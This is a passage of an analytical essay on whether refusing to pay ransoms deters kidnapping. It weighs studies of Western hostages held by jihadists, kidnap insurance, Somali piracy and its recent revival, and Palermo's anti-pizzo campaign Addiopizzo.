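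In *Held Hostage*, Loertscher and Milton (2015) of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point tested Cohen's claim more directly. They compiled a list of 1,485 Westerners kidnapped by non-state groups between 2001 and mid-2015, counting citizens of any OECD country as Western, including those of Turkey and South Korea. Jihadist groups held 399 of the victims, and the kidnappers of another 406 were unknown.

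Loertscher and Milton reasoned that if jihadists had learned which governments pay, kidnappings of those countries' citizens should have grown faster than kidnappings of Westerners in general, especially after 2010. They compared the trends for the six countries with the most victims. The Turkish, Italian and German numbers rose, but not clearly faster than the overall trend. The French and American numbers fluctuated too much to show a trend, and the British numbers stayed fairly constant after 2010. They concluded that the data gave little support to the idea that jihadists chose victims by nationality.

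This test could easily miss a real effect. Citizens of the six countries made up 72 per cent of all the Westerners kidnapped by jihadists, and journalists had reported ransoms or prisoner exchanges by four of the six. If kidnappers had turned towards citizens of paying countries, the overall trend would have risen along with those countries' trends, leaving little difference to find. Kidnappers could also have learned before 2010 which countries pay. The British trend stayed flat while the overall trend rose, which is roughly what Cohen would have predicted, but with only 25 British victims of jihadists, this may well be chance.

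*To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), from the Washington think tank New America, looked at totals instead of trends. Christopher Mellon, Peter Bergen and David Sterman collected public reports on 1,185 Westerners taken by terrorist, militant and pirate groups from 2001 to 2016, including 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French people and 137 Britons. They found no clear link between a country's policy and the number of its citizens taken, and thought that instability in places such as Iraq, Syria and Yemen mattered more.

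France and Britain are the most useful pair to compare because they have similar populations and long-standing ties to unstable former colonies, but opposite reputations for paying ransoms. Kidnappers took almost the same number of people from each.

Loertscher and Milton's figures allow another comparison. If a government's refusal deters terrorists in particular, jihadists should commit a smaller share of the kidnappings of its citizens.

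| Nationality | Taken by jihadists | Taken by others | Jihadists' share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| France | 42 | 94 | 31% |
| Germany | 34 | 89 | 28% |
| United States | 38 | 130 | 23% |
| Italy | 27 | 127 | 18% |
| Britain | 25 | 124 | 17% |

The French and German shares are the highest, as Cohen's theory predicts. But Italy also has a reputation for paying, and its figures are almost identical to Britain's. A single incident can also change a country's share considerably. Jihadists kidnapped 16 of the Germans in one episode in Algeria in 2003, and without them the German share falls to 17 per cent.

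The best evidence for Cohen's view comes from al-Qaeda's kidnappings. Rukmini Callimachi, a reporter who had investigated European ransoms, said in an interview carried by WRVO (2014) that fewer than 6 per cent of the 53 known hostages taken by al-Qaeda's direct affiliates over five years were American. She thought refusal seemed to have protected Americans from capture, but not after it. New America's own figures also support this view. Americans were 19 per cent of all the Western hostages in its data, but only 8 of the 130 (6 per cent) taken by al-Qaeda and its affiliates.

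AQIM depended on ransoms, so it had good reason to avoid people nobody would pay for. It also operated mostly in former French colonies, where there were many more Europeans than Americans to kidnap. Jenkins makes this point against Brandt and colleagues, but it also weakens Callimachi's argument.

### Missing travellers and missing hostages

None of the three studies had data on how many people of each nationality were within the kidnappers' reach. Loertscher and Milton acknowledge that they did not collect travel or visa data. If there were five times as many Americans as French people in the dangerous areas, New America's totals would mean that an American ran only about a third of a French person's risk, and the policy might look quite effective. If there were equal numbers of each, an American would have run more risk than a French person.

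War zones make this worse because people of different nationalities go to them at different times. Many American soldiers, contractors and aid workers were in Iraq and Afghanistan after the invasions. Jihadists and others also seized many Turks in Iraq, often truck drivers, which is the main reason Turkey tops Loertscher and Milton's list.

The kidnapping counts are uncertain. The number of Americans kidnapped since 2001 is 84 in the press release on the Brandt study, 168 in Loertscher and Milton's data and 225 in New America's. The periods and definitions differ, and the last two counts include victims of pirates, but gaps this large leave much room for error. The Monkey Cage's *The U.S. believes that kidnapped journalist Austin Tice is still alive* (2018) warns that databases may contain only a small part of the real total. The largest public database, the Global Terrorism Database, lists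 325 kidnappings by the FARC over 40 years, whereas Colombia had roughly 3,500 kidnappings by all groups in 2000.

Secrecy could bias the comparison in favour of paying. Governments and families often ask the press not to report a kidnapping until the hostage is free. If a government pays and the hostage never speaks in public, there may be no record of the kidnapping, whereas a hostage's murder is hard to keep secret. Databases would then miss more victims from paying countries than from refusing ones.

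Secret payments are a problem for the Brandt study too. It records concessions in about a fifth of the cases involving European Union citizens after 2001. New America found that 81 per cent of EU hostages held by jihadists, excluding Britons, went free. The two sets of cases differ, but it would be surprising if jihadists had let most of those hostages go for nothing. If many payments went unrecorded, the study compared known concessions with a mixture of refusals and secret concessions.

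### What kidnappers know when they strike

All three studies could be broadly right if kidnappers look for Westerners but learn a victim's nationality only later. Loertscher and Milton give several examples of such opportunism. In June 2015 gunmen in Nigeria seized an Argentine agricultural engineer, apparently because he was white, and were confused when he told them he was South American. The group that took 32 European tourists in Algeria in 2003 seems to have been on its way to buy weapons when it decided that ransoms for the tourists could pay for them. A Swiss missionary had lived in Timbuktu for years before kidnappers took her in 2012, after jihadists and Tuareg rebels began capturing territory in northern Mali.

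Some kidnappers also sell their captives, and they need to know only that someone will buy Westerners. In November 2009 a gang in Mauritania seized three Spanish aid workers and passed them on to AQIM. The gang's leader told a news agency that he was a businessman and had nothing to do with al-Qaeda. AQIM later demanded his release from prison as one of its conditions for freeing the Spaniards. Loertscher and Milton found reports of such transfers for 5 per cent of the jihadists' hostages and suspect there were more.

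In the first section's invented example, the ransom is 100 and the kidnapper's costs and expected penalties total 30. Suppose a fifth of the Westerners in a region are American or British, their side never pays, and the others' governments pay 80 per cent of the time. A kidnapper who can't tell the nationalities apart then expects payment in 64 per cent of cases and gains 34 on average. If the Americans and British paid as often as everyone else, the average gain would be 50.

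In this example, refusal by two countries makes kidnapping a third less profitable, but all Westerners benefit equally. A researcher comparing nationalities would find no difference in kidnapping rates and might conclude that the policy did nothing. But Americans would suffer all the harm from the policy after capture, when the kidnappers looked at their passports. A government's refusal to pay would have a positive externality, like the refusals by companies described in the first section.

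This only partly reconciles the studies. Brandt and colleagues linked concessions to later kidnappings within each group of countries. If European ransoms encourage kidnappers to take any Westerner, they should also increase kidnappings of Americans. American refusal would then prevent much less than the 87 per cent increase. Researchers could test this with a model that includes both a group's own concessions and everyone else's.

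Even if concessions encourage kidnapping, refusal may not deter it, because kidnappers can still hope for publicity or a private ransom, as they could in the 1970s. Sandler accepts that refusal does not stop kidnappings, and Horner quotes him as saying that Americans will be the main target "no matter what we do". But Sandler thinks concessions would make Americans even more of a target.

Israel's prisoner exchanges are perhaps the clearest example of concessions encouraging more hostage-taking, though they are only one country's experience. Jenkins notes that Americans admire Israel's toughness and forget that it has released thousands of prisoners for a few captives. It released 1,150 for three soldiers in 1985 and 1,027 for one soldier, Gilad Shalit, in 2011. Among those freed in 2011 was Yahya Sinwar, who led Hamas in Gaza when it attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 and took about 250 hostages.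 Hamas said it wanted to trade them for prisoners, and over the next two years Israel released several thousand people in exchanges that brought home most of the surviving hostages. Hamas had many other reasons to attack, so the earlier exchanges probably explain why it took hostages better than they explain why it went to war. The 2011 exchange also freed a man capable of planning the next attack, which a cash ransom would not have done.

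### Who comes home

There is little dispute about the figures on hostages' fates. Loertscher and Milton found that jihadists killed 47 per cent of their American hostages and 12 per cent of their other Western hostages.

| Nationality | Killed by jihadist captors | Released by jihadist captors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 47% | under 20% |
| Britain | 32% | 24% |
| France | just over 15% | 69% |
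| Turkey | 13% | 85% |
| Italy | 7% | 81% |
| Germany | 0% | 50% |

New America's list gives similar results. Eighty-one per cent of EU hostages held by jihadists went free, compared with 33 per cent of Britons and 25 per cent of Americans. Of the 1,185 Westerners on the list, captors of all kinds murdered 90, including 41 Americans and 14 Britons.

It is unclear how much of this is due to refusing ransoms, because jihadists had other reasons to kill Americans and Britons, whose armies were fighting them in Iraq and Afghanistan. Seven of the 18 Americans in Loertscher and Milton's figure were soldiers captured in Iraq by the forerunners of the Islamic State (ISIS), and a ransom probably would not have saved them. Without those seven, the American death rate falls to about 35 per cent, still roughly three times the rate for other Westerners.

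The timing of the killings is another reason to doubt that refusal explains everything. Jihadists carried out 73 per cent of their killings within 30 days of the kidnapping, often before serious bargaining could have begun. Some captors presumably wanted a killing to film, but others may have killed early because they already knew that no money would come. We can't tell these motives apart from the date of death.

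Loertscher and Milton cite France as evidence that hostility is not a full explanation. AQIM's leader had called France his principal enemy, yet jihadists released most of their French hostages. The British figures also support this view. Among hostages of non-jihadist groups, the death rate was 6 per cent for Britons and 7 per cent for Germans. Families and companies can usually pay such groups, so the government's refusal matters less. Among hostages of jihadists, the rate was 32 per cent for Britons and zero for Germans. Americans fared badly with both kinds of group. Non-jihadists killed 15 per cent of their American hostages and only 3 per cent of all others, so something besides ransom policy clearly contributed to the American deaths.

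The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from Syria. In March 2013 kidnappers seized two aid workers who were travelling together, David Haines and Federico Motka, and the same group held them in the same prison. Motka, an Italian, went free in May 2014, and ISIS beheaded Haines, who was British, that September. Chatham House reports that the families of all the roughly 20 Westerners whom ISIS held received ransom demands, and that every government paid except those of the United States and Britain. ISIS released 14 of its 16 continental European hostages in Syria. It murdered three of the four Americans, and the fourth died in captivity.

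ISIS began killing its American hostages in August 2014, after the United States started bombing it, so revenge was part of the motive. But most of the European hostages were free by then, and a ransom in the spring would have got the Americans out before the bombing began.

An earlier case does not have this complication. In 2009 AQIM murdered Edwin Dyer, a British tourist it had captured along with Swiss and German travellers, who all survived. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Kidnapping, Ransoms, and Sahel* cites his death as an example of the danger to Americans and Britons held alongside citizens of countries that pay. A captor who expects nothing for one hostage can kill that person to frighten the others' governments into paying more. One country's refusal to pay is more dangerous for its citizens when other countries pay.

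Rescue is the main alternative to payment, and it is risky. New America found that the hostage died in 20 per cent of attempts to rescue hostages from jihadists. In December 2014 American commandos tried to free Luke Somers, an American journalist, in Yemen. Somers died, as did Pierre Korkie, a South African held with him, whom the kidnappers were about to release for $200,000. Mellon told PBS that several of the countries that pay lack the military capacity for such rescues, so governments may differ in their capabilities as well as their beliefs.

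### Would paying have saved lives?

Combining the studies allows a rough calculation. Jihadists took 38 Americans in Loertscher and Milton's data and killed 18. If a policy of paying had raised kidnappings by 87 per cent, the highest estimate in the Brandt study, jihadists would have taken about 71 Americans instead of 38. If it had also reduced the death rate to 12 per cent, the rate for other Westerners, about nine would have been killed, half the actual number.

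But that assumes that refusal accounts for the entire difference in death rates. If it accounts for half, the death rate under a policy of paying would be about 30 per cent, and 21 Americans would have died instead of 18. The evidence doesn't show whether the true rate would be above or below the break-even rate of 25 per cent, so even someone who accepts both sets of findings can't tell whether paying would have saved American hostages' lives on balance.

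The calculation also leaves out everyone who is not American, including people killed with the weapons that ransoms buy. European governments paid al-Qaeda and its affiliates an estimated $125 million for hostages in the Sahara and Sahel between 2008 and 2014, according to The Africanists' *Kidnapping in the Sahel has become an industry*. That was a large sum for groups in some of the world's poorest countries. ISIS also had revenue from oil and taxes, and Chatham House puts ransoms at 3 to 5 per cent of its income.

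There is little research on whether ransoms lead to more attacks. Davis and Wilner (2022), in *Paying terrorist ransoms*, examined three cases and found no consistent relationship. In 2025 Tim Lohse and Andreas Nyga published a more formal test, which Insight Threat Intelligence's *How Much Bang for the Buck?* summarises. They compared attacks by JNIM, al-Qaeda's branch in the Sahel, with those by a rival Islamic State group in the region. If both groups' attacks had been following the same trend, an extra rise in JNIM's attacks after a ransom would suggest that the money had an effect. They found such a rise in the number or severity of attacks within 90 days of two ransoms. Two payments are a small sample, and the groups' other income may have changed at the same time.

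The extra victims of kidnapping may not be Westerners either. Most kidnapping victims everywhere are local people, whom the studies of Western hostages leave out. The African Mirror's *Kidnapping crisis in West Africa shifts from foreign to local targets* reports research on how abductions have spread along roads and through rural areas across the region. If European ransoms helped build the groups responsible, they have also harmed villagers in Mali and Burkina Faso.

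### France after 2010

France is the only large country that moved partway from paying ransoms to refusing them during this period. In July 2010 a raid failed to free Michel Germaneau, an aid worker held by AQIM, which then murdered him. President Nicolas Sarkozy called it a major turning point. According to New America, France resolved to pay fewer ransoms and attempt more rescues.

AQIM still kidnapped five French citizens in Niger two months after the announcement. Loertscher and Milton describe a letter in which Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda's leader, asked AQIM to demand that France withdraw from Afghanistan and not to settle for money. Officers in the field did not always share his priorities. In 2012 AQIM's leaders rebuked one commander, Mokhtar Belmokhtar, for accepting too small a ransom for two Canadian diplomats when al-Qaeda also wanted political concessions. A government that refuses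 to pay will probably influence someone like Belmokhtar more than someone like bin Laden.

Jihadist kidnappings of French people peaked in 2013, spread over seven countries. Twelve of the 16 French hostage deaths in New America's data came after the Germaneau raid, and New America blames the harder policy for the increase.

That conclusion is too strong. New America itself links only five of the 12 deaths, including Germaneau's, to actual or threatened raids. France also sent troops to fight jihadists in Mali in January 2013 and joined the bombing of ISIS in September 2014, either of which could have led captors to kill French hostages. And France still paid some ransoms, including to ISIS in 2014.

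The French case therefore doesn't show how kidnappers respond to a firm refusal. Kidnappers believed the French government might still pay even though it threatened to attack them, so they had little reason to stop taking French hostages and more reason to fear a rescue. In Selten's model, too, a refusal is dangerous when kidnappers doubt it.

### Pledges of a common front

If refusal by two countries mostly benefits other people, the obvious answer is for all countries to refuse. At their June 2013 summit in Northern Ireland, the G8 leaders, including those of France, Germany and Italy, "unequivocally" rejected paying ransoms to terrorists. In January 2014 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2133, which Britain had drafted. The resolution, which set no penalty for paying, calls on all states to prevent terrorists from benefiting from ransoms or political concessions and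 to secure the safe release of hostages. A government whose citizens are about to be killed may be unable to do both.

Several governments broke the pledge within months. ISIS released both Motka and four French journalists in the spring of 2014, after the resolution, which France had voted for as a permanent member of the Council. The governments concerned generally denied paying. Davis and Wilner reviewed 20 countries and found wide differences between what governments said in public and did in private.

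Each government has the same reason to pay as the company in the first section, since most of the later victims will be other countries' citizens. Because payments are secret, a government that keeps the pledge can't check whether others do, and one that breaks it can deny it.

In late October 2025 the United Arab Emirates, which is outside the G8, allegedly paid $50 million and supplied military equipment to al-Qaeda's allies in Mali in return for Emirati hostages. If the report is right, the payment equalled 40 per cent of what European governments are thought to have paid in the region over seven years. allAfrica's *Sahel*, an analysis published after the deal, says that countries sooner or later both refuse and pay, even if they hide it.

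### American and British policy now

American policy took its present form in June 2015, after families of the hostages killed by ISIS complained that officials had told them little and threatened them with prosecution if they raised a ransom. President Barack Obama ordered a review but excluded the question of whether the government should pay. His directive kept the rule that the government makes no concessions to hostage-takers, but clarified that officials may talk to hostage-takers and help families who do so.

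The directive also set up a Hostage Recovery Fusion Cell, which brings together staff from the agencies involved, and created posts for a special envoy for diplomacy and an official to deal with families. Congress wrote much of this structure into law in 2020.

Obama also said the government would not prosecute families for paying. Cragin, in *Kidnappings by Daesh*, describes this as a change made under pressure from the families. Jenkins says it merely confirmed existing practice, since Justice Department officials maintained that they had never considered such prosecutions. It was still a real change for families whom officials had threatened. The American government therefore refuses to pay terrorists itself but tolerates private ransoms, much as it did in the 1970s.

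By late 2016 the Fusion Cell said it had overseen the release of about 100 hostages, a quarter of them held by terrorist groups. It gave no details, so nobody outside the government can tell how many releases involved a private payment. New America could identify only six Americans freed since the new policy began, none of them by jihadists.

British policy is formally stricter. The Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to provide money if the giver knows or has reasonable cause to suspect that terrorists may use it, whether the giver is a family paying a ransom or the government. Since 2015, insurers have also been barred from reimbursing such payments. Ransoms to ordinary criminals remain legal.

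Talking to hostage-takers has become more acceptable in Washington. In March 2025 Adam Boehler, a hostage envoy for President Donald Trump, met Hamas officials directly, which earlier administrations had avoided doing. The meeting did not break the rule against concessions. In May Hamas released Edan Alexander, an American-Israeli soldier.

The larger change is in who takes Americans captive. The Foley Foundation's *Bringing Americans Home* (2025) says that governments now hold the vast majority of these captives. Diane Foley, whose son James was one of the journalists ISIS murdered, writes in the report that the American system was built to recover hostages from groups abroad, not to deter anyone from taking them.

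The United States does make concessions to governments. In December 2022, for example, it released the arms dealer Viktor Bout to get the basketball player Brittney Griner back from Russia. In September 2025, Trump signed an order allowing the State Department to designate countries as sponsors of wrongful detention and punish them with measures such as sanctions and travel restrictions. Under the expected-gain formula, the United States is trying to raise the penalty for taking Americans while still making concessions to get them back.

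## Two cases without a ban: insured ransoms off Somalia and protection money in Palermo

Shipowners and navies once responded to Somali pirates with a similar mix of payment and punishment. Ransoms stayed legal and shipowners paid them, while navies made piracy more dangerous. Businesses in Palermo, Sicily, could also legally pay the Mafia protection money, but several hundred publicly promised not to. If reducing extortion required a ban, neither approach should have achieved much.

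Insurers covered many of the Somali ransoms and had already insured people against kidnapping on land for decades. Italy and Colombia both outlawed kidnapping insurance.

### How insurers hold ransoms down

The Conversable Economist blog post *The economics of kidnap insurance* (2017) sets out the obvious worries about such insurance. Kidnappers might target insured people and demand larger ransoms for them. If the insurer resisted those demands, negotiations might fail, and then nobody would want the insurance.

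The economist Anja Shortland (2019), in *Held to ransom*, describes how the industry gets round these problems. An insurer makes money only if kidnappings are rare and ransoms are predictable, and it finds customers only if hostages come home. Unlike a family, it will also have to pay for later kidnappings, so it has a reason to care if today's ransom encourages them.

But about 20 firms compete to sell kidnap insurance. One of them could please a client by paying quickly and generously, and its rivals would bear most of the cost. An ordinary contract can't prevent this, because ransoms vary so much that nobody could prove a negotiator had overpaid. In *Governing Kidnap for Ransom* (2017), Shortland argues that Lloyd's of London, the market where all these firms write or reinsure their policies, solves the problem by acting as a club. Members tell each other in confidence what earlier kidnappings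 cost and follow the same rules for negotiating. Lloyd's can exclude a firm that breaks these rules, which would leave it without the information it needs to price its policies.

The negotiating rules are meant to convince kidnappers that there is little money and that it will come slowly. Employers don't tell their staff that they are insured, so a hostage can't reveal it. A relative or a struggling subsidiary negotiates, because a rich company would attract a higher demand. The family must never raise its offer in response to a threat, since that would teach the kidnappers to make worse threats.

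In one of Shortland's cases, kidnappers in Mexico demanded $1 million for a company owner. The insurer's consultant knew earlier cases in the area had settled for around $100,000. The victim's brother offered $40,000 and then raised the offer in smaller and smaller steps, which suggested the money was running out. On the sixteenth day, the victim's wife pawned her rings to bring the total to $99,814, and the kidnappers accepted. In another case, an aid organisation refused to pay $500,000 for an employee held in Yemen and got the hostage back after 36 days in exchange for an electricity generator.

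Ideally, the final payment leaves the kidnappers with no profit. They have already spent the money on the kidnapping when bargaining starts, so they may accept a sum that would have been too small to tempt them beforehand. In the first section's invented example, the gang's costs and expected penalties come to 30, so a ransom of 30 gives it no gain even if payment is certain. A ban tries to lower the chance of payment, whereas insurers lower the ransom. Halving either one halves the gang's expected takings, but halving the chance of payment means that half of the families who would have paid can't offer a ransom.

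Shortland's *Kidnapping for ransom works like a market* (Good Authority, 2016) reports that about 98 per cent of insured victims of criminal kidnappings come home safely, mostly for ransoms of thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. In Italy, about 12 per cent of hostages died. This difference is weak evidence about the effect of insurance, because the Italian figure covers different gangs and an earlier period. A fair test would compare insured and uninsured victims of the same gangs, but outsiders can't do this because of the secrecy that keeps ransoms low.

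Insurers also try to prevent kidnappings, and some of their methods amount to paying in advance. Their security advisers tell clients which hotels, taxi firms and guard companies to use, and may suggest a local community project or a joint venture with the president's family. Shortland explains that such arrangements can be a disguised way of paying whoever controls the area not to kidnap the client's staff. If that person would otherwise do the kidnapping, the payment is a concession, and part of the industry's success in reducing kidnapping comes from paying protection money instead of ransoms.

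### Britain's 2015 ban on reimbursing terrorist ransoms

Insurers can offer these services only when the kidnappers are ordinary criminals. Under the Counter-Terrorism and Security Act 2015, a British insurer commits a crime by reimbursing a ransom if it knows, or has reasonable cause to suspect, that the payment met a terrorist demand. Because the world's kidnap insurers depend on Lloyd's, the rule also affects families and companies outside Britain.

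There is no good evidence that the ban reduced kidnapping or the sums terrorists received. Any effect was probably small, because providing money to terrorists was already a crime in Britain. The timing also makes an effect hard to detect. ISIS had freed or killed almost all of its Western hostages in Syria by early 2015, so kidnappings of Westerners there would have fallen anyway.

Shortland thinks that excluding insurers makes terrorist kidnappings worse because it leaves the bargaining to government officials, who have no fixed budget, want a quick settlement and don't coordinate with other governments. The ransoms of several million dollars that European governments paid are consistent with this. But most of those payments came before 2015, so the British act can't have caused them, and al-Qaeda might have held out for more than ordinary criminals do, whoever was negotiating.

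The line between criminals and terrorists is not always clear either. In the Somali port of Xarardheere, pirates agreed to give 20 per cent of their ransoms to al-Shabaab, an Islamist group allied with al-Qaeda. According to the World Bank's *Pirate Trails*, a study of where pirates' money went, London law firms that arranged ransoms consulted intelligence agencies to find out when a payment should not go ahead. Shipowners worried that American sanctions on two pirate leaders in 2010 might lead to a general ban on ransoms, but no such ban followed.

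### Somali ransoms at their peak

Somali piracy began partly with attacks on foreign boats that local people accused of fishing illegally. By 2008 organised gangs were seizing merchant ships hundreds of miles out at sea and holding them off the Somali coast. The World Bank compiled these figures with the UN Office on Drugs and Crime:

| Year | Ships hijacked | Ships released for ransom | Average ransom |
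| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2008 | 42 | 22 | $1.4 million |
| 2009 | 48 | 39 | $2.2 million |
| 2010 | 50 | 24 | $3.7 million |
| 2011 | 31 | 32 | $5.0 million |
| 2012 | 15 | 8 | $4.0 million |

In 2005 the average ransom had been less than $400,000. Shortland blames the boom on a few very large ransoms early on, which attracted more pirates. The figures fit her account, but the gangs were also learning to capture larger ships, which would have raised both ransoms and the number of hijackings.

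The insurers' system evidently failed to control ransoms at sea. One reason may be that shipowners, who had the most to gain from a quick settlement, made the decisions. The law firms told the World Bank that owners usually controlled the ransom discussions. An owner loses money every day a ship lies idle, and the ship and cargo may be worth far more than the ransom. Many ransoms also came from ordinary ship insurance rather than specialised kidnap policies.

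Bargaining did become slower, and some negotiations lasted more than a year. By the end of 2010 pirates held 28 ships. They had to pay and feed guards on shore, and they ran up debts to local shopkeepers, who charged them as much as 100 per cent interest. The average ransom still rose by more than a third in 2011, although these costs should in theory have made the pirates settle for less. The crews also spent longer in captivity.

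### The collapse with ransoms still legal

Piracy then collapsed while ransoms remained legal and very high. *Somali Piracy in 2026 is Not Just a Resurgence*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, counts only three hijackings of commercial ships between the first half of 2012 and the start of 2026. Pirates who still held ships continued to collect large ransoms, reportedly $13 million for the two ships they released at the beginning of 2013.

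Something other than a fall in ransoms must therefore have stopped the hijackings, and the first sign was that more attacks failed. Claims Journal (2012) gives figures from the International Maritime Bureau, which collects reports of piracy. Somali pirates carried out more attacks in 2011 than in 2010 (237 against 219) but hijacked fewer ships (28 against 49), so their success rate fell from 22 to 12 per cent.

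According to the World Bank's figures on the pirates' finances, an expedition with two small boats cost about $30,000, and its backers usually took 30 per cent of the ransom, or $1.5 million from an average ransom in 2011. Ignoring the cost of holding the ship, the backers would have lost money only if the success rate had dropped below one in 50. At a success rate of one in eight, a ransom ban would have made expeditions unprofitable only if at least five out of six shipowners had obeyed it.

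The men who carried out the attacks each earned $30,000 to $75,000 from a successful hijacking. At the 2011 success rate, they averaged about $4,000 to $9,000 per attempt and risked death or years in prison. Armed guards and warships may have stopped piracy mainly by making the attacks too risky for the pay, even while piracy was still a good investment for the men's backers.

Some evidence suggests that the guards helped. In 2012 about half the ships in the region carried them, up from 30 per cent the year before, according to Bloomberg's *Cost of Somali piracy fell 13% in 2012*. Hijackings halved, and attempted attacks fell by more than 70 per cent. The Small Arms Survey (2012) also thought guards had reduced the pirates' success rate, but called it an open question whether they made the seas safer overall.

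Shipowners adopted other defences at the same time, such as sailing faster and staying further from the coast. Warships patrolled the area and attacked pirate gangs before they could reach a target, and courts in the region imprisoned captured pirates. These measures overlapped too much for anyone to say how much each contributed.

Conditions ashore probably contributed less. The Conversation's *Somali piracy, once an unsolvable security threat, has almost completely stopped* notes that many experts had thought only rebuilding the Somali state would end piracy, but it ended without any major improvement on land. However, Bueger, a maritime security specialist, includes falling support from coastal communities among the reasons for the decline. He also warned that many of the causes of piracy remained.

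Private security for ships cost about $1.5 billion in 2012, roughly ten times what pirates collected in ransoms in their best year. Much of the benefit of sending a warship went to others, because arresting a gang protects every ship it might have attacked. Governments were therefore tempted to leave the work to others, as they are with a joint refusal to pay ransoms. They overcame this temptation partly because pirates had attacked ships from all five permanent members of the UN Security Council. It may also have helped that warships, unlike ransoms, are hard to keep secret.

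### The revival since 2023

If guards and patrols suppressed Somali piracy, it should return when they weaken, and it has. Navies moved towards the Red Sea from late 2023 because the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, were attacking ships there, and pirates hijacked a handful of vessels over the following months. MarineLink's *Somali Piracy Activity Hits 10-Year High* (2026) reports that the International Maritime Bureau recorded eight incidents off Somalia in 2024, five in 2025 and 13 in the first seven months of 2026. More warships moved to the Strait of Hormuz during the war with Iran in 2026. By September, 15 ships had been attacked and eight hijacked that year, according to The Maritime Executive's *Maritime Piracy in 2026 Fell to 1992 Levels Despite Somalia-Yemen Surge* (2026). That is still far below the peak of more than 200 attacks a year.

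Ransoms may have contributed too. The Global Initiative, a research group that studies organised crime, reports that the owners of a Chinese fishing vessel paid about $2 million for its release after a hijacking in 2024. Pirates seized the same vessel again, and in early 2026 they received another $1.2 million to $1.5 million. Shortland warns that those who pay generous ransoms often become targets again. But incidents fell in 2025, after the first ransom for the Chinese vessel and another for a cargo ship, the Abdullah, in 2024. They rose sharply only when the navies were busy elsewhere. The numbers are small, but the patrols seem to have mattered more than the ransoms.

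RUSI mentions other possible causes, including calm seas, higher oil prices and more traffic as ships avoided the Middle East. Owners had also cut back on security after years without attacks, and in January 2023 the shipping industry had stopped classing the Indian Ocean as a high-risk area. Somali researcher Mohamed Husein Gaas says in Xinhua's *Somali piracy resurgence threatens global shipping amid Red Sea crisis* (2026) that piracy was "suppressed, not solved".

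RUSI also says that none of the commercial ships hijacked in 2026 had armed security. This is strong evidence that guards prevent hijackings only if many ships carry them. If half of all ships had guards, the chance of six random hijackings all hitting unguarded ships would be under 2 per cent, but if only one ship in ten did, it would be 53 per cent. RUSI's claim also may not be entirely true. ABC News' *Somali pirates hijack oil tanker off Yemen in latest attack* (2026) cites reports that two Serbian security guards were aboard one of the six ships, the Lutuf, though they may have been unarmed.

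The six hijackings ended in different ways, according to press reports and *Update on the Piracy Incidents off the Northern Coast of Somalia*, an October statement from the EU's naval force, EUNAVFOR.

| Ship | Seized in 2026 | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honour 25 | 21 April | Somali maritime police raided it on 29 September; five crew members died |
| Sward | 26 April | Pirates left on 11 September, reportedly after a ransom of $1.7 million |
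| Eureka | 2 May | Pirates ran it aground on 29 September and the crew got off |
| Asana | 17 July | Pirates still held it in mid-October |
| Lutuf | 17 August | Pirates reportedly received $2.5 million at the end of August |
| Sibu 1 | 20 August | Somali maritime police raided it on 25 September; the crew were safe and one pirate died |

The two reported ransoms illustrate the trade-off between speed and price. Pirates held the Sward for more than four months. allAfrica's *Somali Pirates Release Hijacked Ship and Crew* (2026) reports that they used it during that time to capture the Lutuf and two fishing boats. The Lutuf brought a larger ransom after about two weeks, perhaps because it was reportedly carrying Turkish weapons. Somali officials disagree about whether ransoms or military pressure got the ships released.

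The raids probably did more to discourage future pirates, since the police arrested up to 21 suspects on the Sibu 1. But the five deaths on the Honour 25 show again how dangerous rescues are for hostages.

### Refusing to pay the Mafia in Palermo

The Sicilian Mafia demands regular payments, known as the pizzo, from shops and other businesses, and may burn down the premises of those who refuse. A common estimate in the early 2000s was that about 80 per cent of Palermo's businesses paid. *The Economics of Extortion*, by Balletta and Lavezzi, found that among Sicilian firms that had paid, the Mafia took about 40 per cent of profits from the smallest and 2 per cent from the largest.

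Paying protection money is not a crime in Italy, but a business that lies to investigators about it can face charges. Since 2009, a business that fails to report Mafia extortion can also lose access to public contracts. Most owners paid because refusing alone was dangerous. In January 1991 Libero Grassi, who owned a clothing factory in Palermo, published an open letter telling his extortionists that he would not pay. Few other business owners supported him, and the Mafia murdered him that August.

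In 2004 a group of young people covered Palermo with stickers saying that a people who pay the pizzo have no dignity. They founded Addiopizzo ("goodbye, pizzo"), which asks businesses to promise publicly that they won't pay and asks consumers to shop with those that make the promise. The group began by collecting promises from shoppers and published its first list of about 100 businesses in 2006. By the time Gunnarson studied the campaign in *Changing the Game*, about 800 firms and 10,000 citizens had joined.

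Addiopizzo also gives extortion victims free help. Volunteers and lawyers go with owners to the police and to court, where an owner testifying alone would be conspicuous. If the Mafia attacks a business for refusing to pay, a state fund, set up in its current form by a 1999 law, compensates it for damage and lost income, provided the owner reports the extortion. In 2007, arsonists destroyed the warehouse of Rodolfo Guajana, a hardware dealer and Addiopizzo member. The authorities helped him find new premises, and he reopened.

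An invented example shows why the number of refusers matters. Suppose a Mafia clan can attack ten businesses a year before the police response does it too much harm. An attack costs the victim €100,000, and the pizzo is €6,000 a year. If only ten businesses refuse to pay, each can expect an attack, so paying is much cheaper. If 500 refuse, each has a 2 per cent chance of an attack and an expected loss of €2,000, so refusing is cheaper. The two options cost the same when about 167 businesses refuse. If the state reimburses 80 per cent of the damage, that number falls to about 33.

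The early members take most of the risk in this example, and customers can help them bear it by giving them extra business. Addiopizzo's shoppers provide something like the subsidy that economists have proposed for ransomware victims who refuse to pay. The public list also makes each promise more credible, since a business that secretly paid would risk its reputation and its new customers.

### Who joined, and whether extortion fell

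In *Resisting the Extortion Racket* (2015), Battisti, Lavezzi and colleagues compared Palermo firms that had joined Addiopizzo with firms that had not. In the 2018 journal version, they found that firms were more likely to join in districts with higher levels of education and economic development, and less likely to join in districts with a larger share of the city's population.

These correlations could have several explanations. Educated customers may care more about where they shop, or the Mafia's hold may be weaker in richer districts. Either way, the businesses most able to refuse may not be the ones that most need to. Some large firms also have less reason to join because they gain from dealing with the Mafia, for example when it helps them win public contracts.

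Attacks on members seem to have been uncommon, although intimidation has not stopped. Former mafiosi told investigators that they avoided shops displaying the Addiopizzo sticker because asking them for money would probably lead to arrest. If this is true, membership protects a business in a way that a secret refusal would not. But joining was also safer for businesses that the Mafia already left alone, so a low rate of attacks on members does not prove that joining protected them.

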